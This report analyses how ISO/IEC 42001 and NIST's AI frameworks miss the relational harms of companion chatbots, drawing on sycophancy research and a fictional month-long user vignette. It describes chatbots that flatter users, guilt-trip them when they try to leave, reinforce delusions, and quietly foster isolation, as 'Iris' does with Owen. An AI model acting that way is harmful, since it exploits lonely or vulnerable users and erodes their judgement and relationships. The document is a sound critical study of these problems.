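# What general AI management standards miss about companion chatbots

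## Companion chatbots and AI management standards

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Examples include Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. Some people also seek company or support from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Both kinds run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and generate replies by predicting likely words.

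Organisations that build or use AI can follow general standards for managing it. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both cover any AI system, from a tool that sorts loan applications to a companion chatbot. Companion chatbots are an awkward case for these standards because the way a relationship with one develops over weeks or months can harm a person, even if no single reply breaks a rule.

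### How a chatbot sustains a relationship

A language model by itself has no fixed character and no memory of past conversations, so developers add both. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, describe how companies such as Replika and Character.AI create a stable persona by retraining a model and writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the conversation and usually hides from the user. The prompt can give the model a name, a life story and an affectionate manner, and tell it to stay in character.

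Makers of general-purpose chatbots use the same technique. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) collects examples from five companies' announcements and documentation. Meta launched 28 characters with backstories, and Google let subscribers describe their own character for Gemini, such as an upbeat running coach. Anthropic, by contrast, used its system prompt to instruct Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's question.

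Memory works similarly, by inserting text. A model processes only what fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once. During a conversation, the earlier messages sit in that window. Between conversations, the software saves facts about the user or retrieves passages from old chats, then adds them to the window before the model generates its next reply. To the user, this feels like being known. Outsiders can see little of this process, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that it remains unclear how commercial chatbots select the details they carry forward.

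Voice and unprompted messages both add to the impression that there is a person on the other side. An app that sends the first message of the day has a place in the user's routine that a search engine does not. Fraser and colleagues draw here on the well-established psychological finding that people respond socially to anything that uses language and plays a recognisable role. They add that users typically know the chatbot is not a person but still respond emotionally.

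Companies have commercial reasons to strengthen these effects. Berrick and Gray note that providers expect personalisation to bring longer sessions and more paying customers, although they see user demand as the main driver. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, JCOTS, lists other features that prolong use, including follow-up questions, curiosity-inducing "teasers" and rewards for daily logins. It also notes that a follow-up question may simply help someone learn, so its presence does not show that a company intended to exploit users.

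### Training on approval, and sycophancy

Developers also shape a model by training it on human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot's model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

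This training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use the term only for inappropriate agreement, such as when a model endorses a mistaken claim or a flattering self-image it should have questioned. This distinction matters for companion chatbots because one that acknowledges a widow's grief is responding appropriately.

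Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when approval training makes sycophancy worse. The direction of change depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and earning a high reward, measured across the answers that the starting model would give. To a first approximation, training pushes the model toward agreement if endorsing answers earn more reward on average than the others. The size of the effect depends on what human raters prefer.

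Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured those preferences in three public datasets and found a weaker lean towards validation than the usual account suggests. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. It was often largest when the user was right. For invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, however, Chatbot Arena showed a gap of 23.4 points in favour of validation, while Community Alignment showed a small gap against it. Such matters include quarrels with a partner or parent, which people take to companion chatbots. The preference for validation seems to depend strongly on who rates the replies and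 what instructions they receive.

Memory has a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about 7 percentage points. Conversation history containing personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, switching memory off substantially reduced sycophantic failures but did not eliminate them. The Meta tests scored one reply to a prepared message, so they cannot show what happens over months of real use. They do suggest that memory, which makes a companion seem attentive, also makes it less likely to correct its user.

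### The blurred line between companions and other chatbots

Definitions of a companion vary because both kinds of product use the same techniques. The Virginia analysts define a companion chatbot by how a company designs and markets it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines one as any AI system that provides companionship to the user, whatever its designer intended.

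The marketing definition is easy for a company to apply, but it leaves out most of the relevant use. In a UK government survey that JCOTS cites, only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The definition by use covers the rest, but a company cannot tell from its own product description which customers are in a relationship with the product. Customers do not always plan such a relationship. Fraser and colleagues report that many start with a practical task and begin to use the chatbot socially later, which one six-month study called "relational drift".

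The Virginia analysts conclude that the distinction is not meaningful for policy. That goes a little far, because their own review also finds heightened risks in products built as companions, including worse responses to teenagers in a mental health emergency. Still, a provider that considers only its product's advertised purpose when assessing risks can overlook a large group of people who use the product for company.

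### Relational harms

Relational harm arises from the pattern of a user's relationship with a chatbot and may not be visible in any single message. For example, a reply such as "I'll miss you" is harmless once but pressures the user to stay if it appears every time they try to leave.

| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Reliance on a chatbot that the user struggles to reduce and that damages wellbeing, functioning or human relationships | A student tries repeatedly to cut down on nightly conversations, fails, and stops seeing friends. |
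| Manipulation | Influencing a user by exploiting emotion or weakness in ways that bypass considered judgement | A user types goodbye, and the companion's reply accuses her of abandoning it. |
| Delusion reinforcement | A chatbot's repeated affirmation or elaboration of a user's false and fixed beliefs | A man convinced that his neighbours spy on him receives new explanations, night after night, of how they do it. |
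| Mishandled crisis | Failure to detect signs of suicide, self-harm or acute distress, or to direct the user to help | A user hints at suicide during a role play, and the chatbot continues the scene. |
| Distress at change or withdrawal | Grief or anxiety after a company alters or removes a persona to which the user has become attached | After an update, a companion of two years has a different manner and no record of its user, who mourns it. |

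Some of these harms are easier for a reviewer to spot than others. A mishandled crisis may be plain from one exchange. Dependency usually isn't, because the evidence lies in the user's life as much as in the chat log. A business decision to withdraw a model can distress users even if none of its messages were objectionable. Knox and colleagues recount that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from its main interface, some of the users who complained were mourning the older model. A company could cause the same distress by correcting an overly flattering persona, even if it meant to improve safety.

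Sycophancy is not on the list of harms because it is a model behaviour, which may or may not injure anyone. It can contribute to several of the harms, most obviously delusion reinforcement. It may also affect people who are not in crisis. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports small but lasting effects on the median user.

The causal evidence behind the table is uneven. Knox and colleagues describe most of their pathways from design choices to injuries as hypotheses for others to test. The Virginia analysts find that chatbot use correlates with emotional and relational harm, but see little evidence so far that particular design features cause that harm across the population.

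### Attachment and benefit

Fraser and colleagues call social engagement with companion chatbots "not inherently pathological" and compare it to the strong bonds people have long sustained by letter and telephone. Loneliness plays a part for some users, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense relationship with a chatbot. These relationships often supplement human ones.

Many users report benefits, such as practising conversation, working through problems and reflecting on themselves. Some of the studies JCOTS reviewed found less loneliness, depression or anxiety, though mostly in small samples and over days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained for mental health treatment, symptoms had improved after two months, but the advantage was negligible after three.

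To judge whether a companion chatbot harms a user, Knox and colleagues compare the user's situation with a world without the chatbot and a world in which a company had designed it more responsibly. By this test, a chatbot can harm someone who is glad, on balance, to have it, if a better design would have spared them guilt or isolation. This seems the right test for judging controls, the measures an organisation uses to keep a risk in check or change it, because a control that only made the chatbot cold would prevent some dependency but also take away support that other users value.

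### What a management system standard is

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) defines a management system as the interrelated elements of an organisation that establish policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. An organisation that adopts the standard has to set an AI policy, assess and treat risks, study the possible impacts of its systems, audit itself and correct what has gone wrong. The standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. In the introduction, ISO says that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", leaving organisations to combine it with other frameworks and their own experience. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance with a comparable aim, but it is not a standard for certification.

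A product safety standard, by contrast, sets requirements for the product itself. One for companion chatbots might require the chatbot to direct suicidal users to help in a stated share of test conversations. A management system standard would instead require the company to show that it had assessed the risk, chosen controls and checked on them, but would let the company decide what share was good enough.

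*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act requires attention to the health, safety and rights of individuals. These aims can conflict for companion chatbots, since long daily sessions may meet a company's engagement target while harming the customer. The impact assessment in 42001 does cover effects on people outside the organisation. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says the goals and definitions of 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires, and the Commission has asked for a new standard.

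European standards bodies are now drafting product-oriented documents. One draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and explicitly considers vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). But the standards the Commission requested concern high-risk systems, and Fraser and colleagues note that the Act has treated companion chatbots as low-risk, subject only to basic transparency duties.

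Committees of experts write most of these texts. National standards bodies take part in ISO and IEC through technical committees, and the two organizations' joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 42001. In Europe, the committee JTC 21 does the equivalent work, with experts from industry, society and academia who join through their national bodies. NIST, a US government agency, publishes its own framework.

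### What certification attests

A company can hire an outside body to audit its management system against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. ISO does not certify anyone. According to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers (ISO, 2015), a certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the company's own stated policy and objectives, and that the company has put it into effect.

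An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 does not test the chatbot itself. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by the International Accreditation Forum and ISO, explains that certification to that older quality standard does not imply that a product meets any standard. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets rules for those who certify against 42001, requires each certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. In that statement, the company lists its chosen controls and justifies including or excluding each one. A certifier can make the audit part of a wider product certification scheme, but that scheme would need its own requirements for the product.

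The same rules set the qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, plus 24 hours of relevant training. The rules do not require a background in psychology or mental health, but auditors must know the risks of the client's business sector. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. A certifier that applied these requirements strictly could put a clinician on the team auditing a companion chatbot company.

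Much therefore depends on what the company decides to look for before an audit. The question is whether a company that follows these standards faithfully would find the relational harms of its own chatbot and choose controls that keep them in check. A company that wants only the certificate could fail its users under almost any standard. The harder case is a conscientious company whose staff work through every clause and rely on the text to know where to look.

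## What ISO and NIST documents say about psychological harm

ISO/IEC 42001 is about fifty pages long. India adopted the standard without deviations, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text. In ISO standards, "shall" introduces a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, and an auditor can hold a company only to the requirements.

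The standard mentions psychological effects twice, both times in its guidance rather than its requirements. The requirements can still lead a company to consider relational harms, but that depends on choices the company makes before it looks at any conversations.

### The company sets the criteria

Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to establish risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the company decides what those criteria are. Under this clause, a maker of companion chatbots could treat any measurable rise in users' isolation as unacceptable. It could also accept dependency in some share of its heaviest users, or write criteria that never mention dependency.

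The company can also choose, within limits, how to define risk. The standard defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad, so a missed engagement target is a risk in the same sense as a user's breakdown. A note allows the company to use a definition from its own sector instead, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety. A companion company that used the Guide 51 definition would define risk in terms of harm to people, but the standard does not require this.

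Clause 6.1.2 sets out the risk assessment. The company identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives and analyses what each could do to the organisation, individuals and societies. It then estimates the likelihood of each, where it can, and ranks the results against its criteria. The company therefore considers effects on individuals only for risks it has already identified as bearing on its objectives. If those objectives are accurate answers, reliable service and protection of personal data, a user can give up her friends for a chatbot without the company failing to meet any of them.

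### The impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 partly makes up for this. It requires the company to determine what a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" could do to individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes this impact assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact. The clause contains no such threshold, so a company must do the assessment even if a law treats its chatbot as low-risk.

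The wording matters for general-purpose chatbots because people may use them in ways that the maker did not intend but that are hardly misuse, such as starting to confide in a homework helper. "Deployment" is broad enough to cover this, but a hurried assessor might consider only intended use and misuse.

The company must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. This could help with distress at change or withdrawal, because a company planning to retire a model or alter a persona could use the assessment to find out who is attached to it. The standard lets the company decide how long the intervals are and which changes count as significant.

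### From assessment to statement of applicability

To treat a risk, the company selects an option, works out which controls it needs, and compares them with the reference controls in Annex A to check that it has omitted nothing necessary. It must also identify any controls it needs beyond that annex. It records the results in the statement of applicability.

A company may exclude a control if its risk assessment did not show a need for it. If the assessment missed a risk, leaving out the relevant control can therefore look justified in the statement of applicability. Managers designated by the company then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. When the company earns more the longer users stay, those managers are accepting risk on behalf of people who do not share the revenue.

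### The 38 reference controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls in nine areas. None of them mentions emotion, attachment or mental health, though several are broad enough to cover a companion chatbot's effects on its users.

| Area | Controls | What the company does | Possible use for a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writes an AI policy, aligns it with other policies and reviews it | A commitment to users' wellbeing |
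| Internal organisation | 2 | Assigns roles and lets staff report concerns | An employee objects to a feature that discourages users from leaving |
| Resources | 5 | Documents data, tools, computing and staff skills | Clinicians among the staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Studies and records effects on individuals and society | Dependency among the effects studied |
| Life cycle | 9 | Sets objectives, then designs, tests, releases, monitors and logs the system | Tests with long conversations |
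| Data | 5 | Manages the origin, quality and preparation of data | A check on whether human ratings reward flattery |
| Information | 4 | Informs users, receives reports and communicates incidents | A relative reports a user's decline |
| Use | 3 | Sets objectives for responsible use and keeps to the intended use | Limits on use as a substitute for therapy |
| Third parties | 3 | Divides responsibility among suppliers, partners and customers | An app maker and its model supplier agree who tests for sycophancy |

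The examples in the last column are not in the standard. A company has to think of them itself, and it can exclude any control it does not consider necessary if it gives a reason.

The text devotes five controls to data and refers readers to ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy, both of which set detailed requirements. It cites no comparable standard on psychological harm. The closest it cites are a standard on human-centred design and a technical report on ethical and societal concerns.

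### Guidance on wellbeing, children and expertise

Annex B explains how to carry out each control and has the passages most relevant to companion chatbots. Under B.5.2, a company should consider whether its system affects people's "physical or psychological well-being", as well as their legal position, life opportunities and human rights. B.5.4 recommends considering the protection needs of children, elderly people, workers and people with impairments. B.5.5, which covers effects on society, includes psychological harms in an example about health and safety.

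A companion chatbot company that took B.5.2 seriously would almost certainly have to ask about dependency. The annex offers little help with answering, since it does not explain how to assess psychological wellbeing, over what period, or in comparison with what. B.5.4 lists areas of impact to examine, from fairness to human rights, but the entry closest to psychological wellbeing is "safety and health".

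B.1 also lets the company exclude this guidance without documenting or justifying the decision, although it must justify excluding a control. Clause 6.1.3 still requires the company to consider the guidance. An auditor could therefore ask whether staff had considered B.5.2, but could not use that passage to demand a written reason for leaving attachment out of an impact assessment.

The auditor would have a better argument under clause 6.1.4, because a psychological consequence is a consequence for an individual. But to make it, the auditor would need to have learned what companion chatbots can do to people from a source other than the standard.

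The guidance on staff has a similar weakness. B.4.6 recommends diverse expertise and gives examples: data scientists, people who oversee AI systems, specialists in safety, security and privacy, AI researchers, and experts in the relevant domain. A company that saw its domain as relationships or mental health would count a psychologist as a domain expert, but one that saw its product as entertainment might hire writers instead. B.5.4 adds that the company should consult researchers, subject experts and users "where necessary".

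Clause 7.2 is stricter, requiring the company to determine what competence its staff need and to ensure that they have it. But it applies to staff whose work affects the company's "AI performance", which depends on the results the company has set out to achieve.

### Monitoring, complaints and incidents

For a chatbot already in use, B.6.2.6 suggests performance criteria such as success rates, error rates and processing time, which suit systems with right answers. It says the task should determine the criteria, but its example tasks (classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction) don't include conversation.

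The annex illustrates the point with the F1 score, a common measure for classifiers. It combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged items that the system flagged correctly, with recall (*R*), the share of relevant items that it caught:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A companion chatbot company could use precision, recall and F1 to evaluate a filter for suicidal messages. If the filter caught 80 of 100 such messages and wrongly flagged 20 harmless ones, all three scores would be 0.8. The company would then decide for itself whether missing 20 suicidal messages was acceptable. The scores would not measure dependency, which is not a property of any one message.

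Other parts of B.6.2.6 suit companion chatbots better. It says assessment methods should reflect real operation and use as closely as possible, which for a companion would mean many conversations over weeks or months. It also says that when people use a system in ways its designers did not anticipate, the company should consider whether that use is appropriate. This applies to users who come for recipes and end up confiding in the chatbot every night.

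B.6.2.6 also suggests monitoring whether the system meets the needs and expectations of interested parties, such as customers. For most software, needs and expectations match, but a dependent user may expect constant affection and be satisfied with a companion that supplies it, while needing something else.

Control A.8.3 requires the company to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts, and the guidance extends this to people other than users. This is valuable for companion chatbots because a man whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced is unlikely to complain, but his sister might. The guidance's only example of an adverse impact is unfairness.

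Control A.8.4 requires a plan for informing users about incidents. The guidance mentions data breaches and AI components in products that affect safety. "Incident" is not among the standard's 26 definitions, so the company has to decide whether six months of worsening dependency counts as one and, if so, when it occurred.

### Objectives and sources of risk in Annex C

Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk for companies that want a starting point. It is "informative", ISO's term for material that contains no requirements, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text states that the lists are not exhaustive.

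The eleven objectives are accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. Safety comes closest to covering relational harm. The annex describes it as the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Health can include mental health, though the annex does not say so explicitly.

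The seven sources of risk are complex environments, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware faults, problems over the system's life cycle, and immature technology. These are mostly ways a system can fail to work as its makers intended, but a companion chatbot can do harm even when it works as intended. The list omits the chatbot's affectionate persona, its user's loneliness and its owner's need for long sessions.

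The omission matters in practice because clause 6.1.2 ties the search for risks to the company's objectives. If a company copied its objectives from Annex C, only the safety objective would lead it directly to look for relational harm.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 add

Two related documents go into more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general approach to risk management for AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 elaborates on the impact assessment, as Dhiman notes. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to 23894 for a fuller account of objectives and risk sources, and for a description of how to analyse effects on the organisation, individuals and society in a single process.

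ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 could help an assessor organise the work, but neither adds to what a company must do to earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 incorporate content from only one other document, ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI concepts and terminology.

### NIST's four functions

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework dates from January 2023. A supplement for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), followed in July 2024 and usually goes by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. Both documents divide the work into four functions, which an organisation repeats over a system's life:

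- **Govern** covers policies, roles and the organisation's tolerance for risk.
- **Map** covers the system's purpose, its users and their expectations, and the likelihood and size of its possible effects.
- **Measure** covers the choice of metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and the testing of the system.
- **Manage** covers the response to each priority risk, which the organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept, and monitoring after release.

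A company that makes companion chatbots might map dependency as a possible effect, measure it with a survey every few months, and then decide whether to redesign the feature that causes it. Under Measure 2.6, the risk remaining at release should not exceed the company's risk tolerance, which the company sets itself, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST is more helpful than ISO on harms that are hard to quantify. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation should document the risks it will not or cannot measure, and the profile suggests explaining why. A company that could not detect delusion reinforcement would then at least have a record of that.

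### Emotional entanglement in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", covers people inappropriately treating a system as human, deferring to it too readily, avoiding it without good reason, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the profile explicitly includes the kind of attachment that can lead to relational harm.

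The section on this risk explains why experts may avoid a useful system and why users may trust one too much. Only one sentence mentions emotional entanglement, saying it could have negative psychological effects.

Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a comment published two months before the final profile, is more concrete. It cites Replika users who complained that the developer had interfered with their romantic relationships by removing erotic features. It also warns that attachment is harder to foresee in products that companies do not design as friends, and names GPT-4o as a case to watch. Users did become attached to GPT-4o, and mourned it the following year.

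NIST suggests 212 actions for its twelve risks and tags each action with the risks it addresses. More than a quarter of the actions are tagged Human-AI Configuration.

| Function | Suggested actions | Tagged Human-AI Configuration | Tagged actions that name emotional entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 14 | 1 |
| Map | 39 | 10 | 0 |
| Measure | 72 | 23 | 0 |
| Manage | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 212 | 58 | 1 |

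The only tagged action that mentions emotional entanglement applies when an organisation decommissions a system. It advises the organisation to consider users' entanglement along with data retention, security and technical dependencies. This is good advice for a company about to withdraw a companion chatbot, but it doesn't help a user who feels unable to leave while the service is still running.

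A second action, GV-1.3-001, mentions emotional entanglement and suggests that organisations consider psychological impacts when they sort systems into risk tiers. It may be the more useful of the two actions, because a company that placed its companion chatbot in a high tier could then scrutinise it more closely from the design stage onwards. But the action lacks the Human-AI Configuration tag, so staff who searched the profile by that tag would miss it.

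Some of the other 57 tagged actions could also address relational harms. One is to involve users in tests that cover crisis situations, and another is to evaluate systems in real-world conditions. A third is to make plans for telling people why the organisation is deactivating a system and what alternatives they have.

Other actions would need adapting to be of much use for companion chatbots. The profile suggests tracking signs of anthropomorphism in an interface, such as human images and mentions of feelings. These are central to a companion app, and the profile sets no limit on them. It also suggests analysing the sentiment of users' responses, but a user's messages may grow warmer as they become more dependent. The one tagged action that mentions "wellbeing" is about people who work on AI systems and are exposed to violent or sexual material during training and maintenance.

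Several tagged actions deal with content provenance, meaning where content came from and whether an AI system made it. NIST's working group had focused on governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly reflect those subjects, which helps explain why the profile can name a risk but offer little to address it. NIST also acknowledges in an appendix that gaps in current measurement make long-term risks hard to estimate.

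### NIST's 2026 report on monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after AI systems are released. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it as AI 800-4 in March 2026. The report draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. It records experts' views and gaps in the literature but sets no requirements.

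One of the document's six categories of monitoring is human factors, which covers interactions between people and systems. The document reports a wider range of challenges in this category than in the others. Human factors also made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of what researchers had written. The document suggests that the subject may therefore be underexplored.

Many of these gaps would affect a companion chatbot company directly. Usage data do not reliably show what users intend or how they see their "relationships" with a chatbot. Companies may not know whether their users are children, which one participant noted changes the stakes. Another participant asked how to monitor sycophancy and anthropomorphism, and classed both as dark design patterns, which work against the user's interests. Another question was how to document changes in people's behaviour as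 they use these systems.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy, so these surveys could miss users who are contented but dependent. Following people for longer requires more logging, and reviewing the logs can intrude on their privacy, a serious concern when users have confided in the chatbot. Incident reports may miss harms that are spread across thousands of people, which, according to work cited in the review, may be impossible to observe in any one person. The review lists how to monitor over long periods, instead of incident by incident, as an open question.

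Nearly two years after the profile named emotional entanglement, specialists still lacked agreed methods for observing the interactions that produce it. Later editions of these documents may address psychological harm better. Dhiman reports that NIST is revising its 2023 framework, but in mid-2026 still treats the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as current. In the profile, NIST promises to add risks and actions as evidence accumulates.

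### The case for open-ended standards

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that it already covers all of this. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, presents the standard on its blog as covering AI companions.

The argument relies more on the requirements than on the guidance. A company must study the consequences of its system for individuals and consider the results in its risk assessment. It must treat the risks that are unacceptable under its criteria, adding controls where those in Annex A are not enough. It must also verify that the treatment works and revise it if it doesn't. A company that understood companion chatbots would identify dependency in the impact assessment, and the remaining steps would follow. On this view, a company that overlooks dependency has applied the standard badly, and a good auditor should notice.

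Keeping a standard open-ended also has advantages. A committee listing harms in 2023 might well have left out delusion reinforcement or grief at the loss of a model, while a general duty to study consequences covers both without amendment. A list can also encourage staff to check only the named items. If specialists were still unsure in 2026 how to monitor human factors, as Rao and colleagues report, a committee in 2023 could hardly have prescribed a sound test.

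### What a duty to assess leaves open

The defence is right about what the standard allows a company to do, but less convincing about what it requires, because a duty to have a process does not determine what the company must find or how much harm is acceptable.

Consider two hypothetical companies with similar companion apps. The first considers psychological effects, judges them minor on the basis of user ratings, and concentrates on prohibited content, setting a maximum failure rate for its filter and checking it every month. The second follows a sample of users for six months, asks whether they have tried and failed to cut down their use, and redesigns any feature that makes such failures more common. Both have risk criteria, documented assessments, controls and regular reviews, so both could plausibly be certified. An auditor might question the first company's reliance on ratings, but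 would find no method or figure in the standard that the company had failed to meet.

Dhiman observes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. For companion chatbots, these can be weak substitutes for a definition in the standard. The company interprets the context and usually writes the contract, which is its terms of service. The law has only recently begun to address these products, and its coverage is uneven.

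Much of the disagreement depends on what a competent user of the standard already knows. Staff who understood how companions foster dependency, how to detect it and when it becomes serious would probably miss little, but they would have brought that knowledge with them. The standard provides some of the knowledge needed for security, since it names data poisoning and model theft as threats and refers readers to a dedicated standard. If a general duty to assess risk made guidance on dependency unnecessary, it would make those security passages unnecessary too.

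Conformity can also matter legally. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence. Under such a provision, a company can get credit for following a general framework without having looked for relational harm.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends more prescriptive standards for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Its precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. The analogy with companion chatbots is imperfect, because a laboratory can test a wire in an afternoon, whereas dependency may take months to develop. But it shows why someone who bears the cost of a failure might want evidence about the product as well as the company's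 procedures.

A general standard can include a subject without prescribing a test for it. Clause 4.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires every organisation to determine for itself whether climate change is a relevant issue. A similar clause about users' emotional attachment would make every company consider it, including one that makes homework helpers, but someone else would still have to decide how much dependency is too much.

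## How bias, privacy, security and incident controls fare against relational harms

General AI standards are most detailed about problems that older software already had, such as unequal treatment, exposed data, intruders and system failures. Managers at a company that handles all of these well might reasonably assume that its companion chatbot is safe. One way to test this is to follow a user whose month goes badly even though nobody breaks a rule.

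### Thirty days with a companion

Owen, a fictional 41-year-old surveyor, moves to a new town after a divorce and subscribes to a companion app. He names his companion Iris, reads the privacy notice, and agrees to let the app remember their conversations and send him notifications.

In the first week he talks to Iris for twenty minutes each evening, mostly about work, and sleeps better. On day 9 a colleague invites him to a pub quiz. He tells Iris he is tired, and Iris replies that a quiet night in sounds lovely too. On day 13 the app sends a notification asking how the phone call with his sister went, because he had said he was dreading it. It went badly. He calls his sister draining, and Iris sympathises. On day 18 he decides to take a week off from the app, and Iris replies that it will miss him but hopes he enjoys the break. He is back the next evening. On day 24 he asks whether to go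 to his sister's birthday party. Iris answers that only he can decide, and that it makes sense to save his energy around people who drain him.

By day 30, Owen is talking to Iris for three hours a night. He has twice tried and failed to cut down. He has seen nobody outside work for a fortnight and often arrives late in the morning, but he has given the app five stars.

A reviewer would pass any one of these messages, and a considerate friend might write several of them. But whenever Owen had to choose between seeing other people and staying in, Iris made staying in a little easier. By the end of the month, his reliance became dependency. He might have stayed home without the app, but a companion that encouraged him to try the quiz would probably have served him better.

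### Bias testing

Bias testing developed around systems that sort people, such as those that screen loan or job applicants. The tester chooses an outcome, measures how often it occurs in each group, and compares the rates. If a chatbot endorses mistaken beliefs in 60% of its replies to women and 40% of its replies to men, the gap is 20 points and the company needs to fix it. The company could close the gap by raising the rate for men to 60%, even though this would make the chatbot worse for men and no better for women.

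These tests are still worth running on a companion chatbot. They could show that it recognises suicidal language in English but not in Spanish, or that it gives older users worse advice. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found some differences of this kind in about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability expressed and estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply. When users stated a significant belief, GPT-4.1 was 19 percentage points more likely to agree with women than with men. When users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question if they scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness.

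Some of the groups were small, and the researchers treat both results as exploratory. A company would find the gap in follow-up questions only by grouping users by mental health, which means collecting or inferring some of the most sensitive data it could hold.

Comparing groups of users does not reveal a change that affects them all equally. In one part of the same data, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The probability that it would answer inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while it set boundaries and referred people elsewhere more often. Chu and colleagues regard this as gradual disengagement, though a clinician might welcome some of the referrals. In either case, comparing men with women would not reveal the trend. Owen's app would also pass such a test, because Iris would have made staying at home easier for anyone.

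### Privacy controls

Privacy controls are meant to keep personal information from reaching someone who should not have it, and to keep a company from using it for a purpose the person did not accept. The company explains what it collects, asks for consent where it needs to, restricts access and deletes what it no longer needs. This matters a great deal for a companion chatbot, where good controls would stop an employee from browsing a user's account of his divorce, and stop the company from selling it to advertisers or keeping it after he closed his account.

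They do much less about how the company uses Owen's confidences within the relationship. The app used what he said about his sister to time a notification and later to shape a reply. He had agreed to both uses, and nobody else saw the information. A strict privacy officer might object that he agreed to let the app remember things for his convenience, not to keep him talking. That objection would be strong if the privacy notice defined the purpose narrowly, but weak if the stated purpose was "personalising your experience".

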